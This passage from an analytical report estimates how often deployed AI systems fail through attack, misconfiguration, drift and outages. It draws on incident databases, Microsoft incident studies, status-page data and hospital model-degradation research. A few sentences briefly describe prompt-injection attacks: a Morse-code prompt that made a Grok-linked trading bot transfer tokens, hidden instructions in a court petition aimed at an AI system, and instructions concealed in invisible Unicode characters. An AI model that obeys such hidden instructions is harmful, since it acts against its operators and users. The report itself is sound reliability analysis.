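Atherton's 148 new incidents look much the same. He places 64 of them under scams, political influence and synthetic sexual images, which usually involve a person misusing a generator that works. Only a few titles describe an attack on an AI system. In one case, somebody reportedly used a Morse code prompt to make a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok transfer $200,000 in tokens. In another, a petition to a Brazilian labour court contained hidden instructions meant to manipulate an AI system called Galileu. That entry's title mentions only an attempt, so the incident may not count as a failure.

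A rise in misuse can increase the intentional share of incidents even if the number of attacks stays constant. If a database receives 10 attacks and 90 accidents in one year, 10% of its incidents are intentional. If it receives the same numbers the next year plus 100 deepfake scams, the share rises to 55%. Attacks may well have increased too, but the tracker's summary gives no trend for them, and a small group can double without much effect on the total. Assessors should therefore not use the intentional share to estimate the likelihood of an attack on a deployed system.

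### What the database records about technical causes

The AI Incident Database also hosts a classification scheme for technical causes, called Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF). Pittaras and McGregor designed it for news reports with little technical detail (*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, 2022). Outsiders nearly always know what a system was for and can often find out which method it used, but they seldom know exactly why it failed.

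An annotator begins with the system's goal, such as face recognition, and looks up earlier incidents with the same goal. The annotator uses the methods in those incidents and their own expertise to infer the likely method in the new one, then infers the likely causes in the same way. Each label is marked "known" or "potential". In the first 41 incidents, 51% of all labels were "potential". The procedure makes good use of limited information, but a wrong guess about one incident can influence the labels of later ones.

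The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page lists five causes at each level of certainty, in descending order. In July 2026 the known causes were:

- generalisation failure, 68 incidents
- unsafe exposure or access, 47
- lack of transparency, 42
- distributional bias, 39
- misinformation generation hazard, 36

The scheme has a label for concept drift, but neither list includes it or any label for misconfiguration or adversarial attack. If the lists show the most frequent causes, concept drift has at most 36 known and 15 potential cases, and possibly none.

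The causes that do appear don't clearly identify drift or misconfiguration. "Generalisation failure" means that a model does badly on inputs unlike its training data, which could result from drift or from a weakness the model already had at launch. "Unsafe exposure or access" could include a wrong permission, but this is unclear from the name alone. The labelled incidents are also a skewed selection. Their most common goals are autonomous driving and face recognition, whereas the most common purpose in the tracker is deepfake video. Krawczyk and colleagues found that most entries contain only basic facts, such as the date and the organisation that deployed the system, and that annotators fill in the optional schemes inconsistently.

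Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, avoided patchy labels by reviewing all 874 incidents in the database as of January 2025. Two of the researchers labelled the incidents separately and could give each one several labels. In trial rounds their agreement reached a kappa of 0.71, which they considered good. They assigned 50.3% of incidents to unreliable or fragile models, 27.7% to malicious use and 3.1% to poor data management.

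Gao and colleagues attribute the low figures for data problems to the database's focus on users. A customer sees a wrong answer but cannot see the pipeline that produced it. Drift and misconfiguration are probably counted in the 50.3% because both look like unreliability to users, who cannot see the cause. The figure for malicious use also does not isolate attacks. It includes people who trick a model into giving up its training data, which is an attack, and people who use one to produce harmful content, which may only be misuse.

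### Risks described in documents

The MIT group behind the tracker also maintains a list of risks, and the two are easy to confuse. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents that classify the dangers of AI. They coded 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional. The documents left the intent of the rest unclear.

These percentages describe what authors have written about. A risk that appears in ten documents can enter the list ten times even if it has never led to an incident. The list also leaves out common faults that nobody found interesting enough to mention. Slattery and colleagues say they could not capture how likely or severe the risks are, so the equal shares don't imply that attacks and accidents are equally likely. The list is useful earlier in an assessment, to check that nobody has overlooked a type of failure.

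### Internal records and surveys

A company's own incident log avoids many of the problems of press reports, because the engineers who write the entries can inspect the system and the company knows how many requests it served. Researchers have studied Microsoft's records of incidents in its cloud services, for example. Such logs overrepresent misconfiguration and other operating faults, which tend to stop a service abruptly and set off an alarm. A model that gets slightly worse each month may never appear in the log. Attacks may also be missing if the security team keeps separate records.

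Most of these logs stay private. NIST's *ai incident database*, a set of slides, identifies product liability as an obstacle to sharing data on accidents and malfunctions. Companies need to catalogue these failures to improve their products, but a customer who sues could use the same catalogue against them. According to the slides, companies already collaborate on security.

*A taxonomy for reporting and describing AI security incidents* (2024) notes, however, that even in security, shared knowledge is mostly about weaknesses, and that the details of a model may be a company's intellectual property. People often know that a model is vulnerable but not whether anyone has exploited the weakness in practice. Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 vulnerabilities in the public AI Vulnerability Database but only ten reports of concrete cases. The report they reproduce involves no attacker and describes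 a model that judged the same neutral sentence differently depending on which country it named.

Surveys can reach organisations that publish nothing. They usually measure exposure by the number of people or companies that answered, which is a poor substitute for the number of systems or how long they ran. Practitioner surveys about security over-represent attacks because their questions are about attacks, but they still miss any attack that the respondent's company didn't notice.

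Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. Gao and colleagues asked 86 practitioners to rate from 1 to 5 how important it was to address various problems. Risks in the data used to adapt a model scored highest, at 4.56, and irresponsible or unintended use scored lowest, at 4.21. The order was reversed in the incident database, which had 66 incidents for the data risks and 270 for irresponsible or unintended use. Neither set of numbers is a failure rate. The practitioners may have rated the data risks highly because they are serious or easy to fix, and users are better placed to notice irresponsible use than bad training data.

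### Experiments

Most measurements of drift come from retrospective experiments. Researchers train a model on data up to a certain date, then test it on data from later months. They know how many cases the model handled and how old it was, so they can calculate an error rate for each month. But nobody relied on the model's answers, and the model usually isn't retrained, as it might be at a bank. Researchers also tend to choose data in which they expect to find drift. The results therefore probably overstate how often drift causes failures in well-maintained systems.

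Laboratory attacks have a similar limitation. Zheng and colleagues describe an experiment on a model that sorts small photographs into ten categories. The experimenters trained the model on 50,000 images, used two standard methods to add misleading noise to images from the remaining 10,000, and counted the model's errors. This measures the share of attempts that succeed, but not how many attempts a deployed system will face.

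Misconfiguration hardly appears in either kind of experiment, because the researchers set up the system themselves, and if they find a wrong setting, they correct it and rerun the test.

### Mandatory reports

A legal duty to report can address both gaps in press reports by raising the share of failures that get reported and requiring companies to state how much they operated their systems. California requires manufacturers that test autonomous vehicles on its public roads to report collisions and disengagements. A disengagement occurs when the vehicle leaves autonomous mode and hands control to the driver. Zheng and colleagues describe research that combines counts of these events with mileage. For example, a company that reported 12 disengagements in 60,000 miles would have a rate of 0.2 per thousand miles.

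A failure rate based on self-driving vehicles' reported disengagements depends on what the law makes reportable. A disengagement may prevent a failure, and a company that tells its drivers to take over early will have more of them than a reckless competitor. Other researchers count errors in a vehicle's perception system as failures instead, which gives a different rate for the same kind of vehicle. Mandatory reports also don't explain what caused an event unless somebody has to investigate. Pittaras and McGregor wrote in 2022 that mandatory reports in aviation have long come with the findings of an analysis, but that AI safety had no such mandate.

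The table below shows the likely direction of bias in each kind of source. These are judgements based on who reports failures and why, because measuring the bias would require a complete count of failures.

| Source | Exposure | Attack | Misconfiguration | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public incident databases | Unknown | Too low for attacks that nobody publicises; too high if misuse counts as attack | Too low | Too low |
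| Internal incident records | Known to the company, seldom public | Too low if security staff keep separate records | High relative to other causes | Too low |
| Surveys | Number of respondents known, amount of operation usually unknown | High if the survey is about security; too low for unnoticed attacks | Too low if nobody asks | Too low if nobody asks |
| Retrospective and laboratory experiments | Known, but chosen by the researchers | Success rate only, no rate of attempts | Almost absent | Probably too high |
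| Mandatory reports | Known where companies must report it, as with mileage | Depends on what is reportable | Hidden unless somebody investigates | Hidden unless somebody investigates |

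## How often misconfiguration and operating errors cause failures

The most detailed published breakdown of a company's own incidents by cause comes from Microsoft, whose cloud services run OpenAI's GPT models and other generative AI for business customers. Configuration problems caused about a quarter of the severe incidents there, and mistakes in day-to-day operation bring the share to more than a third.

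### Severe incidents at Microsoft, 2020 to 2024

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* covers June 2020 to February 2024. The researchers searched Microsoft's incident database for entries that belonged to a generative AI service or had a word such as "GPT" or "LLM" in the title, and found hundreds of thousands. To study causes, they kept only high-severity incidents with a detailed root cause analysis and excluded false alarms.

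The paper doesn't report how many incidents remained, because company policy keeps the absolute numbers secret. It gives only percentages, so readers can't tell whether 24.5% stands for 50 incidents or 500, and they can't work out a failure rate.

Two of the researchers labelled the incidents by hand. They built their categories from 40% of the sample, checked them on another 20%, and labelled the last 40% separately to measure how well they agreed. Their agreement on root causes was very high, with a kappa of 0.93. That figure probably overstates the method's reliability a little, because they did several rounds of labelling and published the best one. They assigned each incident a single cause. If several applied, they chose the one that stood out most in the record, which favours causes the engineers discussed at length.

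| Root cause | Share | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 27.2% | Hardware and its maintenance 17.8%, network 4.7%, storage 4.7% |
| Configuration | 24.5% | Misconfiguration 13.1%, configuration updates 6.4%, missing settings 5.0% |
| Code bugs | 21.5% | Unchecked data 6.7%, badly handled exceptions 6.3%, faults across several systems 6.3%, content filters 2.2% |
| Customers' usage | 14.1% | For example, badly built queries that overloaded the processors |
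| Operating errors | 12.7% | Expired credentials, wrong or outdated software dependencies |

The study uses "misconfiguration" mainly for human mistakes, such as engineers setting up far fewer copies of a model than the traffic needed. A configuration update causes an incident when new settings in one component clash with another, for instance by using a parameter that the latest version no longer has. Missing settings include fixed limits, such as a maximum prompt length, that worked until traffic suddenly grew.

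All three are misconfigurations in the broader sense, which covers permissions and versions as well as settings. Most operating errors probably are too, since an expired credential is a missing permission and an outdated dependency is a wrong version. The share of misconfiguration in this one study is therefore 13.1%, 24.5% or 37.2%, depending on how broadly the reader defines the term.

The way incidents were selected probably raises all three figures. A wrong setting on a shared service can affect thousands of customers at once and so be rated high severity, while a slow loss of accuracy for one customer is not. Requiring a detailed root cause analysis also excludes incidents that nobody could explain, and a wrong setting is fairly easy to explain once found.

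The percentages also cover only failures on the provider's side. If the hypothetical bank used a model hosted by Microsoft, a failed disk and a bad configuration update would look the same to the branch, because either would slow or stop the screening. The bank's threshold of 0.50 would not appear in Microsoft's records, because Microsoft's service would be working normally.

### Attack and drift in the Microsoft data

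The five shares add up to 100%, and none is for attack or drift. (The paper gives code bugs as 22.5% in one place, but that would make the total 101%.) The researchers derived their classes from the incidents themselves, so a cause behind a tenth of the sample would probably have received its own class. A rare cause, or one that engineers described in other terms, could easily have ended up in another class. The lack of a class for attack or drift therefore doesn't show that neither caused any incidents, and the study gives no way to estimate how often either did.

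In at least one case, a malicious user got around the limit on batch size, which controls how much work one request to an image model can ask for. Engineers blocked the user, switched on a check of the value in each request and enforced a maximum. The paper uses the case to illustrate improvised repairs and doesn't give its root cause label, which could be customers' usage, configuration or code bugs. An assessor who gives attack priority over misconfiguration would count the case as an attack, but one who does the opposite might count it as misconfiguration, since the check apparently existed and only needed switching on.

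In a second example, an attacker could hide instructions in certain Unicode characters that don't appear on the screen but that a language model can still read. Engineers added code that removes these characters from users' requests. The researchers call this a possible route for an attack and don't mention anyone using it, so it counts as a weakness.

Drift is harder to find in the data. Degraded answers were the main symptom in 10.7% of incidents. Drift could cause this, but so could faulty hardware, misconfiguration, code defects and misuse, which the researchers name as causes of unexpected output. For example, they mention worn-out graphics processors that turned answers into gibberish.

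A cloud provider would also miss most drift because it falls outside the provider's responsibility. If the tax office changes its form and a hosted model misreads the new form, the bank's screening fails even though the provider is still delivering the same model. A low count of drift at a cloud provider is therefore weak evidence of how often its customers experience drift.

*A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024), which reviews 160 papers and code repositories, does include both data drift and external attacks among the failures of AI services. Those classes come mostly from published research, where both subjects are popular, so neither their presence here nor their absence at Microsoft is a good guide to how often such failures happen. The survey also lists outdated models as a deployment fault. A model usually becomes outdated because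 the world has changed, so an incident log that used this scheme could record drift as an operator's mistake.

### Failures that people notice before monitors do

Engineers or customers, rather than automated monitors, were the first to report 38.3% of generative AI incidents at Microsoft, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. The researchers suggest this is because nearly half of the generative AI services (45.9%) were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other kinds of software. They also point out that the monitors were less varied, with about 26 different ones for every 100 incidents that monitors reported, compared with 74 in the other services.

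Monitors can only detect problems through something countable. For example, one monitor reproduced in the paper raises an alarm when more than 4% of calls fail within 60 minutes. It would not detect a model that answers every call promptly but wrongly, so that incident would enter the database only if a person noticed the bad answers and reported them. The 38.3% is therefore the share of incidents that monitors missed and people caught. Failures that neither caught are not counted in the data.

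A made-up example shows how this can distort the shares of causes. Suppose 100 failures come from wrong settings and produce error messages, while another 100 come from drift and only make the answers worse. Monitors and people together detect 95 of the misconfiguration failures but only 30 of the drift failures. Of the detected failures, engineers then find the root cause of 80% of those from misconfiguration and 40% of those from drift.

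| | Misconfiguration | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Actual failures | 100 (50%) | 100 (50%) |
| Noticed | 95 (76%) | 30 (24%) |
| Noticed and explained | 76 (86%) | 12 (14%) |

A study that includes only incidents with a known cause, as Microsoft's did, would find misconfiguration more than six times as common as drift, even though the two were equally frequent.

Counting incident tickets without removing false alarms overstates failures, more so for generative AI than for the other services. False alarms made up about 9% of generative AI incidents (11.0% of those that monitors reported and 6.6% of those that people reported), compared with about 4% in the other services.

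Error codes can also be misleading. A web service normally returns a number with each reply showing whether the request succeeded. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a measurement study of hosted models, found that some providers returned a success code with an error message inside the reply, and others returned an empty reply when a request failed. A customer who counts only error codes would record some of these failures as successes. The study doesn't give the number of requests behind these cases, so their frequency is unknown.

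### Google's review of a training pipeline

Before large language models became a commercial service, Google engineers Papasian and Underwood (2020) reviewed outages in one of the company's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines in *How ML Breaks*. They classified each outage by whether its cause involved machine learning and whether it came from distributing the work over many machines. Most outages were not specific to machine learning.

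Their abstract gives no figures, but a colleague's later slides do. According to McGlohon's *Demystifying ML in Production*, the review covered 15 years of written investigations and found that 30% of outages were inherent to machine learning and 40% to distributed systems. These were separate questions, so an outage could belong to both groups, and the share that belonged to neither is between 30% and 60%.

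The review has no published figure for misconfiguration, which could belong to either category in both divisions. McGlohon lists the usual problems as rollouts that were not validated correctly, overload, and unexpected interactions between systems. A rollout is the release of a change to running systems, such as the update that reset the bank's threshold.

Failures described as "not specific to machine learning" can still involve drift. The later *Nothing to Recommend It* (Underwood, 2021) describes an invented outage at an online yarn shop. The weather turns warm, customers start searching for lighter yarns, and the main supplier runs out of them. The shop's recommendations become odd and revenue falls. Underwood classifies the outage as not caused by machine learning, because the model was up to date and ran correctly. But the new searches changed the model's inputs, which counts as drift.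 If the reviewers at Google applied the same reasoning to real outages, some of the 70% that they did not consider inherent to machine learning may have involved drift.

In the story, customers had been complaining for several days before anyone investigated. Underwood says that model quality is hard to monitor, so many incidents first become known in public. This is consistent with the high share of incidents at Microsoft that people reported.

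### What a count from 2025 adds

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), a newer study from Microsoft, analysed all 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 on a platform that serves mainly language models. Of these, 94 (60%) were failures of the inference engine, the software that loads a model and computes its answers. Another 31 (20%) were infrastructure failures, 25 (16%) were errors in model configuration, and 6 (4%) were operational failures such as a badly set alert.

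The two studies draw the boundaries between failure classes differently, so the 16% is not directly comparable with the 24.5% in the earlier study. Eight of the infrastructure failures, about a quarter, came from misconfigured deployment templates, the files that specify how to set up a model on the servers. Counting those eight as misconfiguration would raise the total to 33 incidents, or 21%, and adding the six operational failures would raise it to 39, or 25%.

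Even that may be too low. Most of the engine failures were labeled as timeouts or exhausted resources, which describes how the engine failed but not why. Engineers dealt with some timeouts by changing settings, such as the cap on the amount of text waiting for processing. A timeout that an existing setting could have prevented would count as a misconfiguration under the rule for missing controls, but the study doesn't give a count of these.

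When an incident had several causes, the researchers chose the one that came first in the written summary. This rule is easy to apply, and agreement was high (a kappa of 0.89 on a sample of 31 incidents). But the result can depend on the order in which an engineer happened to describe events.

The sample also seems to contain no silent failures, in which every request succeeds but the answers are wrong. Six error codes account for all 156 incidents, and a silent failure would have no such code. This may partly explain why automatic systems detected 74% of the incidents before customers reported them, a larger share than in the earlier study. Better monitoring may be another reason.

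Ranganathan and Microsoft's earlier researchers both counted incidents, so their counts don't show how often a single request fails. The newer study includes that rate for only one customer. In February 2025, 2.72% of that customer's requests ended in a timeout error. After engineers changed how the service handled long requests, the share fell to 0.47% in March. The researchers chose this customer as an illustration and say others saw similar improvements.

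Bug reports provide a rough comparison from outside Microsoft. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) attributes 242 bugs, 23% of its sample, to configuration. In one case, a malformed setting in the engine llama.cpp made the system hang without warning. Some of the reported bugs may never have stopped a service.

| Source | What it counts | Configuration alone | With related classes |
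|---|---|---|---|
| *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* | Severe incidents, 2020–2024, number secret | 24.5% | 37.2% with operating errors |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | 156 severe incidents, April–June 2025 | 16% | 25% with deployment templates and operational failures |
| *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* | Bug reports | 23% | No comparable figure |

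As a starting estimate, an assessor could reasonably assume that misconfiguration and operating errors cause 15% to 40% of the severe failures that a model provider notices and explains. Both incident studies come from the same company, so the range across the industry may be wider.

### Outages at public language-model services

Outsiders can count outages from the status pages where providers announce problems. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) used these pages to study eight services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*. Their dataset, *LLM Service Outages and Incident Reports* (2024), runs to the end of August 2024. Yu and colleagues cite 173 ChatGPT outages in 2023, or about one every two days.

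The number of outages depends heavily on how an outage is defined. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) presents a registry that includes 17 model vendors and covers January 2025 to October 2026. These vendors published 5,291 status reports, which Wu reduced to 3,085 incidents by merging reports of the same event. Of those incidents, 709 were disruptions relevant to software developers that lasted between an hour and a day. The count of raw reports is therefore more than seven times the count of these longer disruptions.

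The 17 vendors had 709 disruptions in 650 days, or about 23 per vendor per year. This average assumes that every vendor operated and reported problems for the whole period. A vendor that announces every small fault will look less reliable than one that announces few, so the figure is a poor basis for comparing companies.

A provider's outage causes a failure only in systems that need the model at that moment. Wu studied people who write automated trading programs for the Ethereum blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of addresses releasing new programs fell to about two thirds of the usual level, but programs already in use kept trading. An outage would force a bank to stop screening payslips if it sends each one to a hosted model, but not if it used the model last month to write its own screening software.

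Outages appear to have become more frequent. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* relays an analysis of complaints on Downdetector, a website where users report problems. The analysts counted the days on which a service received more than ten times its median number of complaints. Four major AI apps had a combined total of six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, with 39 of the 51 at Anthropic's Claude. The share of the apps' combined operating days rose from about 2% to 14%.

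Growth in the number of users may account for part of the rise. If the analysts took each median over the whole period, a service with far more users in 2026 would pass the threshold more easily that year, even if it had become no less reliable. Similarly, in Microsoft's data, the volume of generative AI incidents rose nearly tenfold after GPT-4 came out, as millions of people began to use such models.

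Status pages are much less useful for identifying causes. In its entry *Errors on API Endpoints* (2025), OpenAI reported that it was investigating a problem and then that all services had recovered, but gave no explanation. Anthropic's 2025 postmortem is far more detailed and traces bad answers to three separate faults. Public reports on conventional cloud services can also leave out causes. In *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports*, Chu, Ilager and colleagues (2026) collected 3,087 public reports from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and found that Amazon and Google don't disclose detailed root causes. They tested six language models on the Microsoft reports, and the best result matched the human label for the root cause only 74% of the time, so automatic labelling would add errors of its own.

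A rough estimate can combine the frequency of disruptions in the public data, which give few causes, with the mix of causes in Microsoft's studies, which give no frequency. If 16% to 37% of the 23 long disruptions a year came from configuration or operating errors, each vendor would have about four to nine such disruptions annually. This calculation applies one company's mix of causes to 17 others, and severe incidents in an internal database are not the same events as disruptions on a status page. The estimate is precise enough to distinguish several disruptions a year from one a decade, but not four a year from nine.

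### Failures per change

A trigger is the event that turns an existing fault into a failure, and it can differ from the cause. If a new release contains a bug, the bug is the cause and the release is the trigger. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* reports that engineers ended 15.2% of severe incidents by undoing a change. They returned to an older version of the code or of a software library in 8.9% of severe incidents and restored old settings in 6.3%. Changes probably triggered a larger share of incidents, because engineers sometimes correct a bad change instead of undoing it.

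These figures support measuring exposure to operating faults by the number of changes. Suppose the bank's central software team made 150 changes to the screening system over three years. Six of them led to a failure. Three other failures happened without any change, two because a credential expired and one because of a surge in loan applications. The expected number of failures in a year is then

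$$F = b + p \times n$$

where $b$ is the number of failures a year that no change triggers, $p$ is the share of changes that lead to a failure, and $n$ is the number of changes in the year. Here $b$ is 3 ÷ 3 = 1 and $p$ is 6 ÷ 150 = 0.04. The bank's yearly average over the period was 9 ÷ 3 = 3 failures.

| Changes planned for next year | Forecast from the yearly average | Forecast from $b + p \times n$ |
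|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 50 | 3 | 3 |
| 100 | 3 | 5 |
| 250 | 3 | 11 |

The two forecasts agree only if the bank keeps making 50 changes a year. The yearly average is far too low if the bank moves to daily releases, and too high if it freezes the software. Even with a freeze, the forecast doesn't fall to zero, because credentials still expire.

Failures per change also allow a fairer comparison between teams. Suppose one team makes 200 changes in a year and has four failures, while another makes 20 changes and has two. The first team has more failures but a lower failure rate, 2% compared with 10%. It may make smaller changes, so its lower rate doesn't prove that it works more carefully.

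Any count of changes has this problem. If the bank combines ten small updates into one large release, $n$ falls from ten to one, but everything that could have gone wrong in the ten updates can still go wrong in the release, so the failure rate for small updates no longer applies. The bank should keep its unit of change the same, for example by counting each edit to a settings file as one change, and should count routine edits separately from major upgrades.

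An update that goes to all 40 branches counts as one change. Trying the update at one branch first doesn't alter the chance that it contains a mistake, but it can prevent most of the harm. The log also has to link a failure to an earlier change, as with the payslip accepted in April because of the March update.

McGlohon points out that changes enter a machine-learning system through its programs, settings and data. The bank decides when to release new programs and settings, but new data arrive every day without anyone approving a release, and a supplier can change the data's format without notice. A count of releases in the bank's deployment log would not include these data changes.

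Neither Microsoft study reports how many changes the engineers made, so the bank can't take a value of $p$ from either one. The bank can usually calculate its own from its release and incident records.

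## How often models degrade after deployment

Hospital studies and audits of commercial language models report declines ranging from almost nothing in ten years to the loss of nearly all predictive value. These studies are closer to real use than the experiment behind the common claim that 91% of machine-learning models get worse after deployment. That experiment used historical data and deployed no models, so the 91% figure doesn't measure the share of working systems that fail.

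### What the 91% counts

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested four standard types of regression model, which predict a number rather than a category: a linear model, a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network. They paired each model with each of 32 datasets, making 128 pairs. Fifteen of the datasets covered flight delays at American airports, 11 covered share prices, four covered delays to hospital examinations, and two covered the weather in Basel.

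The researchers imitated deployment by picking a random date, training a model on the year of data before it, and testing the model on data from some later date. They ran 20,000 of these simulations, though the paper leaves unclear whether that is the total or the number for each pair. They measured decline as a relative error:

$$E_{rel}(dT) = \frac{MSE(t_0 + dT)}{MSE(t_0)}$$

Here $t_0$ is the training date, $dT$ is the model's age, and MSE is the mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between prediction and outcome. Suppose a model of waiting times has an MSE of 100 at training and 150 a year later, so its relative error is 1.5. The typical error is the square root of the MSE, so it has grown from 10 minutes to about 12.2, an increase of 22% rather than 50%.

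Vela and colleagues observed degradation in 91% of the pairs (116 or 117), but they don't define "degraded". In a separate chart, they count a model as accurate while its relative error stays below 2.0, but they don't say whether they used this limit for the 91% figure. They may have counted a pair as degraded whether its error rose by 5% or tripled.

The 128 pairs also contain much less information than 128 unrelated systems would, because 26 of the 32 datasets cover flights or shares, and a hard winter can delay flights at several airports at once.

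The choice of data could bias the figure in either direction. The researchers kept only models that predicted well at the start and only datasets without gaps or abrupt changes in the outcome, which excludes sudden drift such as the tax office's new layout in the hypothetical bank example. But, as is usual in retrospective experiments, they did not retrain the models as they aged. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI for examining tissue samples, warns that the 91% is not an estimate of how many pathology tools will degrade, and the same caution applies to bank software.

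### Gradual, abrupt and erratic decline

The experiment is more useful for showing how models degrade. In some pairs the error rose slowly, and occasionally it fell again. In others it stayed low for a long time and then rose suddenly. One neural network worked well for a year before its error grew sharply, while a linear model trained on the same data remained accurate throughout.

A third group of models became less predictable. Their median error stayed fairly low, but the gap between good and bad results widened. If the bank's model gets 1% of decisions wrong in one month and 9% in the next, its error rate in each month is four percentage points away from the 5% average.

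Some errors varied with the seasons. A network trained on three months of weather data had much stronger yearly swings in error than the same network trained on a full year. A model like this can perform badly in summer and recover by winter without anyone changing it.

Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is a phenomenon of its own, which drift can trigger but doesn't fully explain. That goes too far if drift means any change in the joint distribution of inputs and answers, as Lu and colleagues define it. A model that nobody alters is a fixed function $f$, and its expected squared error at time $t$ is

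$$\mathbb{E}_{(X,y) \sim P_t}\left[(y - f(X))^2\right]$$

If $P_t$ stays the same, so does this error, apart from random variation. A lasting rise therefore requires a change in the data, though it may be too subtle to see in a plot of the outcomes. The experiment supports a weaker claim, that the same drift can greatly increase one model's error and barely affect another's. If the bank's alarm monitors only the data, the bank can't tell which has happened.

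### A sepsis model and a change of diagnosis codes

Hospital studies usually report a model's AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose a model gives scores of 0.8 and 0.4 to two patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and scores of 0.6 and 0.2 to two patients without it. The patient with sepsis scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

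Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022), in *AI Gone Astray*, wanted to know how two commercial sepsis models, from Epic and Dascena, would age. The companies keep their models private, so the researchers built replicas from the published lists of inputs. They trained them on intensive-care records from one hospital for 2008–2010 and tested them on later patients. These are the AUCs of the neural-network versions:

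| Replica | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's inputs | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Epic's inputs without diagnosis codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Dascena's inputs, mainly vital signs | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |

By the last period, the replica of Epic's model performed little better than chance, mainly because the hospital had switched in October 2015 from ICD-9 to ICD-10, a newer version of the international system of diagnosis codes. The model was trained on the old codes and couldn't process the new ones. An assessor might even classify this as a broken data pipeline.

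When Yang and colleagues removed the nine inputs that relied on the codes, the fall in AUC shrank from 0.204 to 0.045. When they trained and tested the model on all years mixed together, including those inputs raised the AUC only from 0.783 to 0.787.

The three-year averages probably also hide how sudden the drop was, since only the last 15 months of 2014–2016 came after the switch.

Part of the remaining decline may come from a change in what counted as sepsis. The hospital began taking fewer microbiology samples early in a patient's stay. The recorded time of onset depends partly on when doctors order those samples, so the average moved from 9 hours to 12.

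Yang and colleagues point out that their results don't directly describe the commercial products, and that a hospital might have retrained its model.

The coding change also affected models that predict deaths. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues used records from the same hospital to train a separate model on each year from 2008 to 2019, then tested each model on every year. Models did best when the training and test years were on the same side of the coding change, even though the researchers had already grouped the old and new codes into common chapters. Models trained on later years also did worse on patients from earlier years, so the mismatch in coding mattered and not just the model's age. The admission dates are uncertain by up to a year, which may make the break look sharper than it was, but the conclusions held when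 the researchers grouped the data into three-year periods.

Other models trained on this hospital's records held up much better. *Model Evaluation in Medical Datasets Over Time* (2022) reports that performance was fairly stable, as were the distributions of most of the important inputs. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) reports that the average loss of a model that predicts deaths rose only from 0.08 to 0.10 in ten years. Over the same decade, models from this hospital therefore collapsed, declined slowly or stayed nearly stable, depending on the task and the inputs.

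### Clinical systems that nobody changed

Replicas can show what might happen to a deployed model, but *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems that doctors were using. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds during the 18 to 24 months of follow-up.

| System | AUC at validation | AUC after month 6 | Calibration slope at validation | Calibration slope after month 6 |
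|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: worsening condition of inpatients | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| C: diagnostic support | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| D: risk estimated from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

Calibration is the match between predicted and actual frequencies. If a model predicts a 20% risk for each of 100 patients, about 20 of them should fall ill. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks set too high and low risks too low. In systems A and B, the slope fell within the first six months, but the AUC barely moved.

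All four systems got worse, though system C's fall in AUC was within the margin of error. Declines in calibration were associated more with missing and late inputs than with changes in the patients. For instance, recent vital signs or laboratory results were more often unavailable when the model made its prediction.

This is some of the most direct evidence on deployed systems, but it comes from one researcher's study of only four anonymous systems at one organisation. He excluded any system that its owners had retrained or adjusted during the study period. This exclusion could overstate decline by leaving out well-maintained systems, or understate it if the owners had intervened because a model was failing.

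A model with a good AUC can also make serious errors, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model on 2016 and 2017 records of emergency patients at an Australian hospital. The model estimated each patient's chance of admission, and the researchers added up the estimates to forecast how many beds the hospital would need. When they ran it on records from 2018 to 2023, the AUC rose slightly, from 0.860 to an average of 0.875, but the average daily error in the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42.

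The hospital admitted about 62 emergency patients a day, so an error of 7.42 beds is roughly 12% of daily admissions. The starting value of 0.04 makes the model look more accurate than it is, because it comes from the training data. The best quarter of the simulation, with an error of 0.47 beds, might be a fairer baseline. In the worst quarter the error was 13.1 beds. Retraining every three or six months cut the average error to between 4.0 and 4.5 beds, but the error still rose over time.

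A similar model for children got worse on both measures. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* reports that the AUC of an unchanged model fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, while its bed error rose from 2.73 to 10.6. With weekly retraining, the bed error in 2024 was 1.78.

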